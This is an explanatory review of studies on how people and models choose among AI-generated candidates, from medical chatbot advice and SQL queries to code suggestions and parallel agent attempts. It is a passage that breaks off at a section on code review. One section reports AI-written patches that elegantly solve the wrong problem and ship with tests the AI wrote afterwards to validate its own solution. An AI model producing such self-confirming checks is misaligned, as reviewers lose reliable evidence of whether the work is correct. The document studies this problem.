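Participants who pass over a correct diagnosis seem to trust the chatbot too little. Yet Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) concluded in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* that people trust such advice too much, even when it is often wrong. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, however, reports experiments in which people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Those experiments measured intentions, and people may behave differently when they are ill.

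These findings are compatible, since someone who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones will reject some right ones and accept some wrong ones, however trusting they are. Lay people seem to judge medical answers differently from experts. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, another review, describes a study by Zada and colleagues in which experts and non-experts judged 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete questions and agreed on only 34% of them. This doesn't prove that the non-experts were too lenient, since they could have been stricter than the experts.

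People who can't judge an answer can still check it elsewhere, but few do. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About half of the 63 had followed the advice, and about a fifth had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The percentages are imprecise because so few respondents had used chatbots.

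Using a chatbot without success doesn't necessarily discourage people. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, despite naming fewer relevant conditions. Participants did have some sense of their own limits, since they tended to be more confident in their chosen course of action when it was right. A person could use that by acting on the answers she is sure of and taking the rest to a doctor.

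Medical knowledge seems to help a great deal in some cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew better than a lay person what to tell the model and which suggestions to believe, but the results don't show how much each advantage helped. However, Bean and colleagues cite a study in which even physicians with a language model barely outperformed physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

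### Exams and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions, which is much cheaper than running trials with people. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions that matched their scenarios from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

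The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted people's choice of action and did not predict the conditions people named. With ten scenarios per model, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship. Still, a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected nearly twice the success that people had. The researchers therefore call for tests with real users before release.

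### Objections and newer models

The participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI in medicine at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies based on written cases are not enough to establish how accurate these tools are at home. It recommends recruiting people in advance and following them when symptoms occur. A real patient can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk. The control group worked from the same scenarios, so the use of invented cases doesn't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions.

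StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, anticipated another objection, that a chatbot can't be expected to diagnose what nobody has told it. Andrew Bean answers in The Star that users shouldn't have to compose the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. This seems right for a product that the public uses, but it addresses only the first loss. Even if a chatbot asks every necessary question, the user can still pick the wrong diagnosis from a list that includes the right one.

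Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that chatbot advice is "substantially better than nothing", since many people can't easily see a doctor. But anyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine, and the control group did at least as well with that. Its members often ended up on the NHS website, so people in countries without a public source of that quality might have done worse.

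The most serious objection is the age of the models. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since phased out the version they tested. Better medical knowledge alone could hardly have changed the result, because the old models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. Newer models may well be better at getting that information from people. OpenAI told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. But *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) found that success still fell by about 20% on average when models had to ask for evidence instead of receiving it all at once. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, also did substantially worse when it had to ask.

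It is harder to say whether people have become better at choosing among the suggestions, because tests of newer products often leave lay people out. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, for example, tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). A trial in China could help. It had 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration*, but its results don't seem to have appeared yet. Participants answered a question about diagnosis and urgency, consulted either a search engine or a 2025 DeepSeek model, and answered again, so the trial can show how often people using each tool changed wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones.

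At a clinic in Boston, 98 patients talked to Google's chatbot up to five days before an appointment and received a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. The patients had real symptoms, but a doctor was there to help them choose among the candidates, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have fared with the list at home.

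## Non-programmers choosing database queries by their results

A computer can run several candidate programs in seconds, and someone who can't read code may still recognise the right result. She may therefore choose better by judging what the programs do than by looking at their code. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built a system called APEL on this idea, described in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. They tested it on queries in SQL, the standard language for getting information out of databases, generated by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex is long obsolete, so the scores are out of date, but the method works with any model that can propose several queries.

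### How APEL chooses its questions

One of the paper's examples is the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." A candidate query lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names on both lists. Even an expert could read this query and miss the error. But if Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither student owns both animals. A correct query compares students instead of names, and returns nothing. Anyone who can read a table with two students can tell which result is right.

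APEL looks for such tables automatically. Codex first writes 4,000 queries for the request. The system discards those that don't run, merges queries that give identical results on 1,000 random databases, and keeps the 16 most common groups. Before anyone answers a question, the system estimates how likely each group is to be right from its share of the remaining samples, called its *prior probability*.

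The system then searches for a small database on which the most likely candidates disagree. It generates many large random databases and keeps the most informative one. It then repeatedly deletes 5% of the records, trying different deletions when one makes the database less informative, and selects the most informative version with at most 30 records.

"Informative" has an exact meaning here. The uncertainty about which candidate is right is the *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the candidates' probabilities. It is 0 bits when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The *information gain* of a database is the expected drop in entropy from asking about it:

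information gain = H before the answer − average H after the answer

Suppose there are only two candidates, the flawed pet query with a probability of 60% and the correct one with 40%. The person sees both results and a third option, "none of the above". APEL at first assumes that people know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random among the three options. Under this assumption, the person would pick the right result 80% of the time and each of the other two options 10% of the time.

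She picks the empty result. Bayes' rule multiplies each query's probability by the chance that she would give this answer if that query were right. This gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the correct query and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the flawed one. Dividing each by their sum raises the correct query's probability to 84%, and a second answer in its favour would raise it to 98%. The entropy is 0.97 bits before she answers and averages 0.54 bits afterwards over her possible answers, so the information gain is 0.43 bits. A database on which both queries return the same result provides no information gain, however many records it contains.

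The databases that best distinguish between candidate queries often contain unnatural records. Zhong and colleagues found that such records confused people, for example when one put the United States in Asia or when two people had the same name. APEL avoids these records when it can, but the error in the pet query only shows when two students share a first name.

The person never sees the queries or their probabilities, and the results appear in random order, so the machine's ranking can't anchor her. The ranking still influences the outcome through the prior probabilities, so a mistaken answer from her may not eliminate a candidate to which Codex gave a high probability.

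### Eleven students and the original experts

The selectors were 11 university students with no SQL experience who weren't studying computer science. After watching a 12-minute video, they worked on 240 requests from Spider, a standard collection of requests with queries written by database experts. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request, and each student answered up to three questions about it, using databases of about eight records. The system estimated each student's reliability from how often they agreed with the other students and with Codex, and weighted their answers accordingly.

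Individual answers were right 72% of the time. The machine's first choice was right on 59% of the requests, and the query that APEL chose after the students' answers was right on 75%. Since the ceiling was 88%, the students' answers captured 16 of the 29 available points, or 55% of the headroom. The original experts' queries were also right 75% of the time:

| Difficulty of request | Machine's first choice | After students' answers | Ceiling | Share of headroom captured | Original experts |
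|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 91% | 38% | 93% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 91% | 58% | 78% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 92% | 61% | 63% |
| Hardest | 36% | 47% | 69% | 33% | 50% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 88% | 55% | 75% |

Several factors may help explain why the students tied with the experts. The experts wrote their queries from scratch, while the students chose from Codex's candidates. Spider's creators had also favoured short queries because the models of the time handled longer ones poorly. Many of the 61 expert queries that Zhong and colleagues corrected fail only in special cases. One finds the youngest person but returns a single name even if two people are tied for youngest. Another counts concerts per singer but omits singers who have given none. Small databases are good at exposing such errors. Two of the researchers also used APEL to produce the corrected answers, which may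 have favoured the system. However, they kept the original query whenever the request was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

A single student helped much less. When the researchers eliminated every query that conflicted with one randomly chosen student's answers, accuracy was 67%, so about half of the gain came from pooling several people's answers and allowing for mistakes. On easy requests, using a single student's answers lowered accuracy from 78% to 75%.

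### Why the hardest requests stayed hard

On the hardest requests, the ceiling was only 69%. When the pool for these requests did contain a correct query, APEL chose it 68% of the time, compared with 85% across all requests.

Some questions required too much mental arithmetic. One asked students to add 170,115 and 50,456, and others required the average of several nine-digit numbers. APEL measures a question's difficulty by the number of records, so a tiny table full of huge numbers counts as easy. Other requests were ambiguous. "Houses or apartments with more than 1 room" could include every house or only those with more than one room, and a student can't tell from a table which one the writer meant.

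A simulation suggests how much the students' mistakes lowered accuracy. Zhong and colleagues replaced the students with a program that always gave the right answer, and treated Spider's original queries as correct. With at most three questions per request, accuracy rose from 72% to 91%. The maximum possible was 94%, so the program achieved 86% of the possible gain, compared with 55% for the students. The two tests used different answer keys and somewhat different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that three questions are usually enough if the answers are reliable.

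The simulation also showed the value of small databases. Asking about Spider's sample databases gave 86% accuracy, but those contain 33,295 records on average, far too many for a person to read. APEL's databases contained an average of ten records in total across all the questions about a request.

### Programmers approving tests

Programmers can read code, but they may do better by judging its behaviour first. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested this with a system called TiCoder in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and prioritises tests that about half of the programs pass, because about half of the programs will then be eliminated whether the programmer accepts or rejects the test.

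Fifteen programmers from Microsoft and universities each did three short tasks in Python. Each task came with five candidate programs, one correct and four with bugs that a model had produced. For one task, the programmers saw the candidates directly. For another, they first said whether two tests should pass or fail, and for the third, they supplied the expected outputs. In the last two cases, the system removed any program that conflicted with their answers.

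The programmers judged the code correctly 40% of the time without tests and 84% of the time with pass-or-fail questions. With the questions, they also reported a lower mental load, 28 out of 100 instead of 45, and took no longer. When they had to supply the outputs, they were correct 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than 40% in such a small study.

Eliminating programs can't account for most of that improvement. The researchers chose tests whose correct answers would leave three or four of the five candidates, which would raise a random pick's chance of being right only from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The tests probably also helped the programmers understand the task. One man who saw only the code struggled to ask what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until he made up an example, while those who saw tests already had examples to point to.

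Recognising a right output also seems easier than producing one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test that gave 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] agreed with it, but when the programmers had to supply the answer themselves, half of them said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had proposed it. A proposed test can therefore be wrong but plausible, and accepting one in TiCoder removes every correct program, whereas in APEL a mistake only lowers their probability. The researchers recommend letting people skip a test when they are unsure.

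They also simulated users who never make mistakes, on a larger collection of short Python problems. One answer raised the share of problems that GPT-4 solved from 67% to 82%. Four more answers raised it only to 84%, and the ceiling was 87%. If most of the gain usually comes from the first question, an organisation could get much of the benefit without asking people so many questions that they lose patience.

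### When only the user knows which program is right

Some candidates differ because the request has more than one meaning. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One program keeps a single copy of the 2 and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Both are reasonable interpretations, so even an expert programmer would have to ask the user which one she wants.

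Lahiri, who also worked on TiCoder, argues that AI should help people turn such informal wishes into specifications that a computer can check, and calls this *intent formalization*. The simplest specification is a test like TiCoder's. More demanding ones are conditions that a program checks every time it runs, or mathematical statements that software can prove for all inputs. A complete specification can be used to generate the program.

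This moves the selection problem to the specification, since only the user can confirm that it expresses what she wants. Experts can misjudge specifications too. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check against concrete examples revealed this flaw.

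Newer systems ask more general questions about behaviour. Socrates, the tool presented in *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), describes a kind of input and offers a few possible outcomes. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the result have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? In a study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give the right output for a specific input. Giving the output meant typing out tables or marking objects in photos, while APEL's questions only require picking a result from a list, so the comparison doesn't show that Socrates' questions are easier than APEL's.

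Differences in accuracy compound when a system asks several questions. Socrates asks about four and removes every program that conflicts with an answer. If errors are independent, someone who is right 88.5% of the time has a 61% chance of answering all four correctly, compared with 17% for someone who is right 64.1% of the time. With perfect answers, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks, while earlier methods failed on roughly 15% to 25%. Most of those failures occurred because the earlier methods stopped asking once the remaining programs agreed on a fixed set of inputs, even though the programs still differed on others.

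*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) reports that well-chosen questions identified the intended program among 1,514 candidates in fewer than five rounds on average, while random questions took 94. Always asking the question with the highest information gain may not minimize the number of questions, because a question may be useful only in combination with another. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) cites a 2004 theorem by Dasgupta that this strategy needs, on average, at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 11 even for 16 equally likely candidates.

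### Ambiguity in current database tools

Models now write SQL far better than Codex did. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems score above 80% on Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider. But most such tests use long, precise requests, and less detailed ones can be ambiguous. The seemingly clear request "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995" allows 32 different queries, because revenue can be before or after discounts and with or without returned goods, the nation can be the customer's or the supplier's, and any of four dates could determine the year.

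Hu and colleagues built a system that lists each ambiguity separately, lets the user pick a meaning, and immediately shows the resulting table. In tests on ambiguous requests with a simulated user, the system produced the intended result 58% of the time with GPT-5 and 52% with the newer GPT-6-sol. GPT-6-sol wrote better SQL once someone had resolved the ambiguities, but it found all of them on only 41% of the tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5. As with the medical chatbots, how well a model performs on its own is a poor guide to how well it will work with a person.

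Eight people who regularly analyse data tried this system and an ordinary conversation with clarifying questions. They rated the system as less frustrating than the conversation (2.0 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale) and as taking less effort. They were almost equally confident in the results of both, but the questionnaire didn't measure whether the results were right. Similarly, *AmbiSQL* (2025) offers possible meanings in drop-down menus, and *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) applies the idea behind APEL's search to clarifying questions. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) cites a study in which non-experts strongly preferred picking from options to writing detailed specifications.

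### Letting a second model judge the results

A language model can also take the person's place. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) groups candidate programs by their outputs and asks the model which of two groups' outputs fits the task better. It compares every pair of groups this way and keeps the group with the most wins. It then asks the model for an input on which the remaining programs differ, and runs them to check that they do.

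The second step matters because different programs can produce the same output by coincidence. If the task is to compute the length of a word and the only test word is "Banana", a program that always returns 6 passes. Testing it on "Apple" reveals the error. Removing this step lowered the system's success rate on one collection of problems by 7.7 points, while removing the comparison of outputs lowered it by 24.6.

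On average, ExPairT-LLM chose a correct program 13 percentage points more often than the best earlier selection method. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen left out tasks where either none or all of the candidates were correct, so these scores measure how well the system selects, not how often a user would get a working program. A model may well select better than a novice when the task description is complete. If the description omits how to remove duplicates, however, the model's choice can only be a guess at what a particular user wants.

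### Business users who saw explanations instead

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to judge an AI's work from plain-language accounts of eight data analyses and their results. The researchers warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list its shortcomings, and offered a bonus for the best lists. Participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and each missed some serious ones.

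Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and just five of the ten participants noticed. Most failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which any marketer should think of. Participants tended to comment on the general approach and overlook what was missing. One chief marketing officer complained, "we're just supposed to trust the results", and several others wanted graphs or concrete figures.

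In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu split the explanations into clear steps, and for half of the tasks they added two alternatives to each step. Eight of nine participants noticed the pricing error with clear steps alone, but only four of nine did when they also saw alternatives. Participants who saw alternatives found more flaws on four of the eight tasks and fewer on three others. The alternatives were often technical, such as another formula for measuring prediction error, and may have distracted people from simple mistakes. Where the alternatives helped, the flaws people found weren't directly related to them, so they may simply have made people think harder.

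APEL's students also chose among alternatives, but they could compare the consequences of each one in a small table, whereas the business users had to imagine them. This probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks differed too. Finding every weakness in an open-ended analysis is harder than picking one of a few results, and a table of eight records would not show that an analyst had forgotten about holidays.

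### What the method needs

People can judge candidates by their behaviour only if the candidates can be run safely and repeatedly. Database queries usually qualify, since they can run on an invented database. A program that sends emails or changes stored files must run in an isolated copy of its environment, and a program that gives different results each time is hard to compare. This method doesn't work for essays or marketing plans, which can't be run.

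The system must also be able to find a small input that reveals the difference. A human selector can't use a difference that appears only after a million records, or only in an answer that nobody can work out by hand. APEL sometimes needed several minutes to find one database, and preparing the questions for 240 requests took about 100 hours of processor time.

People can choose correctly only if the pool contains a right candidate. One Spider request was for the recording company that was founded first, but the database gives only the founding years of orchestras. The right answer is that the data can't settle the question, and APEL had no such candidate. A student pointed this out in a comment box. APEL always returns its most probable query, even if people keep choosing "none of the above". An organisation using such a system should therefore treat repeated "none of the above" answers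 as a reason to generate new candidates or hand the task to an expert.

Finally, users can only select for properties that are visible in the output. Zhong and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish an efficient query from a slow one, or a readable query from a hard-to-read one, if both return the same table. The same limit applies to security. A login program that admits the right people but stores their passwords unprotected would pass every test of who can log in.

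## Programmers choosing among code suggestions and parallel agent attempts

A program's output doesn't reveal whether it stores passwords safely, so someone has to notice that kind of flaw in the code. In *HILDE*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) studied how well programmers notice such flaws when an AI assistant offers them alternative code.

Sixteen of the 18 participants were students and two were professional software engineers. All of them used AI programming assistants at least a few times a week, but on average they rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5. Each did two short tasks with an ordinary assistant, which offered up to five complete suggestions per request, and two with HILDE, which the researchers had built on the same model. The researchers picked tasks on which the model was likely to write unsafe code, but they didn't mention security to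 the participants. They asked for code that participants would feel comfortable adding to a public project.

One task was to save a new user's name and password in a database. Programs normally store a *hash* of the password, a scrambled version that nobody can directly unscramble. SHA-256, a popular hash function, is a poor choice for this because it is fast, so a thief who steals the database can try huge numbers of guesses. Functions such as scrypt are safer because they are deliberately slow. A *salt*, a random value added to each password before hashing, also stops the thief from attacking all the passwords at once.

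The ordinary assistant only ever suggested SHA-256 without a salt, so even a security expert could not have picked a secure hashing method from its suggestions. Every solution that participants wrote with it used insecure hashing. The basic tests that came with the tasks wouldn't have helped either, since 70 of the 72 solutions in the experiment passed them.

### Why repetition isn't evidence of correctness

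One participant reported taking the first suggestion for almost every request. When the same pattern kept appearing in the suggestions, five participants mistook it for "standard procedure" or "the only true way to do this".

Agreement among five samples from one model is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among five programmers who work separately. The programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but the samples all reflect the same training. If insecure code was common in the training data, the model will tend to write it every time.

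Suppose there are two ways to do something, one right and one wrong. On 70% of such questions, the model produces the right way in nine samples out of ten. On the other 30%, it produces the wrong way in nine out of ten. A single sample is then right 66% of the time. If five samples agree, the chance that they are right is 70%, and even a thousand matching samples would not raise it, because they only show which way the model usually produces. If five independent programmers, each right 66% of the time, all chose the same way, they would be right 96% of the time.

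Trusting repetition is especially harmful when the model occasionally produces a safe version. If one sample in 50 is safe, a set of five contains a safe one about 10% of the time. That sample will usually be the only safe one in the set, so a selector who trusts the majority will mistake it for an error.

Some sets contained safe suggestions, but participants often couldn't tell which were safe. One looked through several ways to read a user's input, including secure ones, but accepted an insecure version despite vaguely remembering hearing that the function scanf was unsafe. Another chose a safer function for reading files without knowing why it was safer. Several complained that the suggestions were nearly identical, or that it took time to see how they differed.

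### How HILDE presents the choice

HILDE offers alternatives for single steps in a program, rather than alternative whole programs. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. HILDE takes the most likely alternatives at each step and has the model finish the line from each one. A second, smaller model compares each new line with the original, briefly explains the difference, and labels it significant, minor or incorrect.

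HILDE then chooses which steps to highlight by combining the model's uncertainty with the second model's estimate of how much each alternative matters. Uncertainty alone would be a poor guide, because a model may be uncertain about a variable's name, which makes no difference, and confident about a popular function that is insecure. In the password task, a programmer could click on the highlighted hash function and see scrypt in a list of alternatives, with a note on why it was stronger. If she chose it, HILDE rewrote the rest of the code to fit.

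Participants using HILDE produced solutions with an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities per person, compared with 3.89 with the ordinary assistant. They also spent 76 seconds on each suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36. The researchers counted 42 occasions on which someone deliberately replaced insecure code, 71% of them with HILDE.

The study had only 18 participants, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, although Anaya González and colleagues found that it was unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit may also be smaller in everyday work, since the tasks made security mistakes easy and the researchers had tuned HILDE slightly towards finding them. HILDE also changed several things at once. It widened the pool, pointed out the important decisions and explained the options, and it may have helped simply by slowing people down. The researchers do cite an earlier study by Vasconcelos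 and colleagues in which highlighting the model's uncertainty brought no benefit by itself.

HILDE sometimes led participants to an incomplete fix. One task required a program to read files only from a permitted folder. People using HILDE often picked an alternative that blocked one way out of the folder, but none picked the function that also guards against symbolic links, which are shortcuts to files elsewhere. Participants were about as confident with HILDE (4.4 out of 5) as with the ordinary assistant (4.5), so their confidence didn't indicate the remaining flaws. Three participants also found the highlights and options overwhelming at times, as Virk and Liu's business users may have too.

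### Choosing among complete attempts

Commercial coding tools have instead made the candidates larger. Several agents each attempt a whole task, and the user keeps one result. OpenAI added this option to Codex in June 2025. In its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, the company invited users to explore several solutions and "pick the best approach".

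Each attempt starts from the same clean copy of the project (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*). The user then opens each attempt's *diff*, a list of the lines it adds and removes, and applies the one she prefers. According to *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex leaves this selection entirely to her. In another forum post, *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a user wanted Codex to recommend an attempt. Meanwhile, this user was pasting all four patches into a separate GPT-5 conversation and asking which best matched the original request.

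Cursor 2.0 let users run up to eight agents on a single prompt. In version 2.2, released in December 2025, an AI judge picked a winner once all the agents had finished and explained its choice. A Cursor employee said on the company's forum that the judge examined each solution's logic and explored the codebase to confirm that the solution was correct, but didn't specifically consider style, architecture, size or cost. In version 3, from spring 2026, a parent agent comments on the attempts, and the user can ask it to merge parts of several. Cursor's current documentation doesn't mention an automatic recommendation.

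These comments can save a lot of reading. In a demonstration with five models, described by AI Engineer (2026), the parent agent pointed out which models had taken the same approach and which had not, so a user could read one attempt from each group instead of all five. She could also make the same mistake as the HILDE participants and assume that the largest group is right.

When an AI judge recommends an attempt, that attempt is the machine's first choice and the baseline for measuring the user's own picks. Cursor's announcements include no figures on how often the judge or the users choose the best attempt. A program merged from several attempts needs its own tests, because it wasn't part of the comparison and parts that work separately may not work together.

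Even professionals find complete attempts hard to compare. One user complained on Cursor's forum that agents sometimes produced wildly different file names and structures. Comparing attempts is easier when the user can see the results, such as by previewing versions of a website, just as APEL's students could choose between queries by their results. When a change isn't visible, such as a repair to the login system, the user has to read the code or rely on tests.

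Since attempts by one model tend to be similar, Vaughan recommends using models from different companies. Agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between samples from one model, but they can still fail on the same problems, as the two models in Iyengar's maths test often did. Another Cursor user always chose the best model and never ran several agents. For a team, running several agents is worthwhile only if the results it selects are better than what the best model produces alone.

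### Voratiq's case for running several agents

Voratiq, which makes an open-source tool for running coding agents against each other, argues that the best agent for a given task is hard to predict, so running several and selecting the best result leads to better code. In the company's figures, which cover 211 tasks and 18 agents, the top agent won only 24% of the tasks, and the top seven together won 91%.

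The argument is plausible. If different agents succeed on different tasks, a team that uses only one will miss good solutions from the others. Extra attempts may also cost little compared with an engineer's time. The tasks came from the company's daily work on features, bug fixes and internal tools, so the results may be more relevant to other companies than scores on short exercises.

An agent "wins" when its code is applied to the codebase, so a win records the reviewer's choice, not an independent measure of quality. If seven agents wrote equally good code and a reviewer picked one at random each time, each would win about 14% of the tasks, and the winners would be even more varied than Voratiq's. Reviewers seem to have had some preference for the top agent, since the other six averaged about 11% each. But we can't tell from these figures how often the top agent's losing attempts were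 worse than the winners, or whether they would have worked just as well.

The 18 agents are also less varied than 18 unrelated models would be. On a leaderboard Voratiq published, six of the top seven are variants of GPT-5.2, some of which differ only in how long the model may think. If the win figures cover the same agents, much of the variety among winners could come from chance differences between attempts by closely related models. The leaderboard's ratings also draw on AI agents' rankings of the attempts, so they only partly reflect people's decisions.

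Voratiq has an interest in the conclusion, because its tool is useful only to teams that run several agents. A second reviewer could test the claim about quality by comparing each winner with the top agent's attempt at the same task, without knowing which one the team had merged. Counting the bugs that later appear in merged code would not be enough by itself, because nobody knows how many the rejected attempts would have caused.

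### Filtering before a person looks

An organisation can spare its reviewers some work by discarding bad candidates automatically. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, studied this with *ranking models*, which estimate from a program's text whether it is right, without running it. On a set of competition programming problems, they measured how often the top choice among 64 candidates was right after different preliminary checks:

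| Check before the choice | Most common program | Ranking model's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Syntax check | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| One test | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Ten tests | 17.1% | 18.1% |

The full set of tests, which by definition identifies every right program, reached 20.7%. A single test brought both methods most of the way there, and after it the choice between them made little difference. Checking for syntax errors hardly helped, because the ranking model already put most of those programs near the bottom. (The most common program does badly without tests partly because the researchers counted programs as the same only if their text matched after reformatting, which is rare for long programs.)

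The programs that the ranking model overrated were often nearly correct. In Python, one slash divides and keeps the fraction, while two divide and round down, so one missing slash can make a program wrong. Another common error was removing items from a list while looping over it, which makes the program skip some of them. A person skimming a diff could easily miss either error, but running the program on a suitable input reveals it at once.

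The researchers also report that, in a ranking of 128, the programs eliminated by tests placed an average of 31 places higher than those with syntax errors. This is weaker evidence of overrating than it seems, because ten tests eliminated at least 90% of candidates on the competition problems, and a group that large has an average rank near the middle however good the ranking is. The rise in accuracy from 6.3% to 18.1% is stronger evidence.

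A reviewer should be no less careful with a program because it has passed a filter. The wrong programs that remain have errors the filter's tests can't detect, so they may be harder to recognise than those the filter removed. A tool could also show the reviewer how many candidates failed. Many failures suggest a hard task, and the programs that pass then need a closer reading.

### Tests that share the candidates' mistake

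Tests are less useful when the same model writes both the tests and the code. In *grounding coding agents via dixit*, a senior developer describes reviewing AI-written patches that elegantly solve the wrong problem. The patches often include passing tests, but the AI wrote them after the code to validate its own solution.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, tested this by adding a false statement to the descriptions of programming tasks. In one example, the description wrongly implied that a list was sorted. The winning program looked for the first even number and assumed all the later ones were even too. The model had written its tests under the same false assumption, so none contained a list that would expose the error. The pool of 64 programs included one that checked every number, but the tests favoured the wrong one.

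With the largest open model in the study, the false statements lowered the share of correct selections on one problem set from 85.8% to 72.0%. About half of this drop occurred because fewer tasks had a correct candidate in the pool. The other half came from selection errors, as the share of tasks where the pool contained a correct program but the tests favoured a wrong one rose from 4.7% to 12.0%. This increase ranged from 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points across models and problem sets.

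The researchers then kept the same programs but removed the false statement from the instructions for writing tests. Selection improved, so the statement had made selection worse partly through its effect on the tests. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence barely changed the kinds of inputs the model tested, so the description's extra length was not the cause.

More tests of the same kind helped little. For a smaller model, extra tests raised the share of right selections from 77.0% to 78.0%, and generating more programs lowered it slightly. A separate check that didn't rely on the false statement raised the share to as much as 82.4%, capturing 42% of the headroom above the original selections, compared with 8% for the extra tests. He and colleagues could also estimate which selections were likely to be wrong from patterns in the test results. Their estimate ranked a task where the tests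 had led to a wrong program being selected over an available right one as riskier than a task where they hadn't about 85% of the time. This could help a team decide which tasks most need a person's attention.

The researchers inserted the false statements themselves, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary requests contain them. When a request does contain a false statement, the person who wrote it may believe the statement, and in that case having her approve the tests will not correct the error. If she thinks every customer has a surname, she will see nothing wrong with tests in which every customer has one, but running the candidates on real customer records could reveal the mistake.

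## Reviewers accepting or rejecting a growing stream of AI-written code

A colleague usually reviews a programmer's pull request, whether the programmer picked the code from several AI attempts or took the only one. This reviewer tends to be a skilled programmer who knows the codebase, so if she is a weak selector, it is mostly because she lacks time. She judges one change at a time, and she now receives far more of them because of AI tools.

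### What code review catches

Programmers review each other's code mainly to find defects. According to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), field studies have found that review also makes code easier to maintain, spreads knowledge and keeps a team aware of what is changing.

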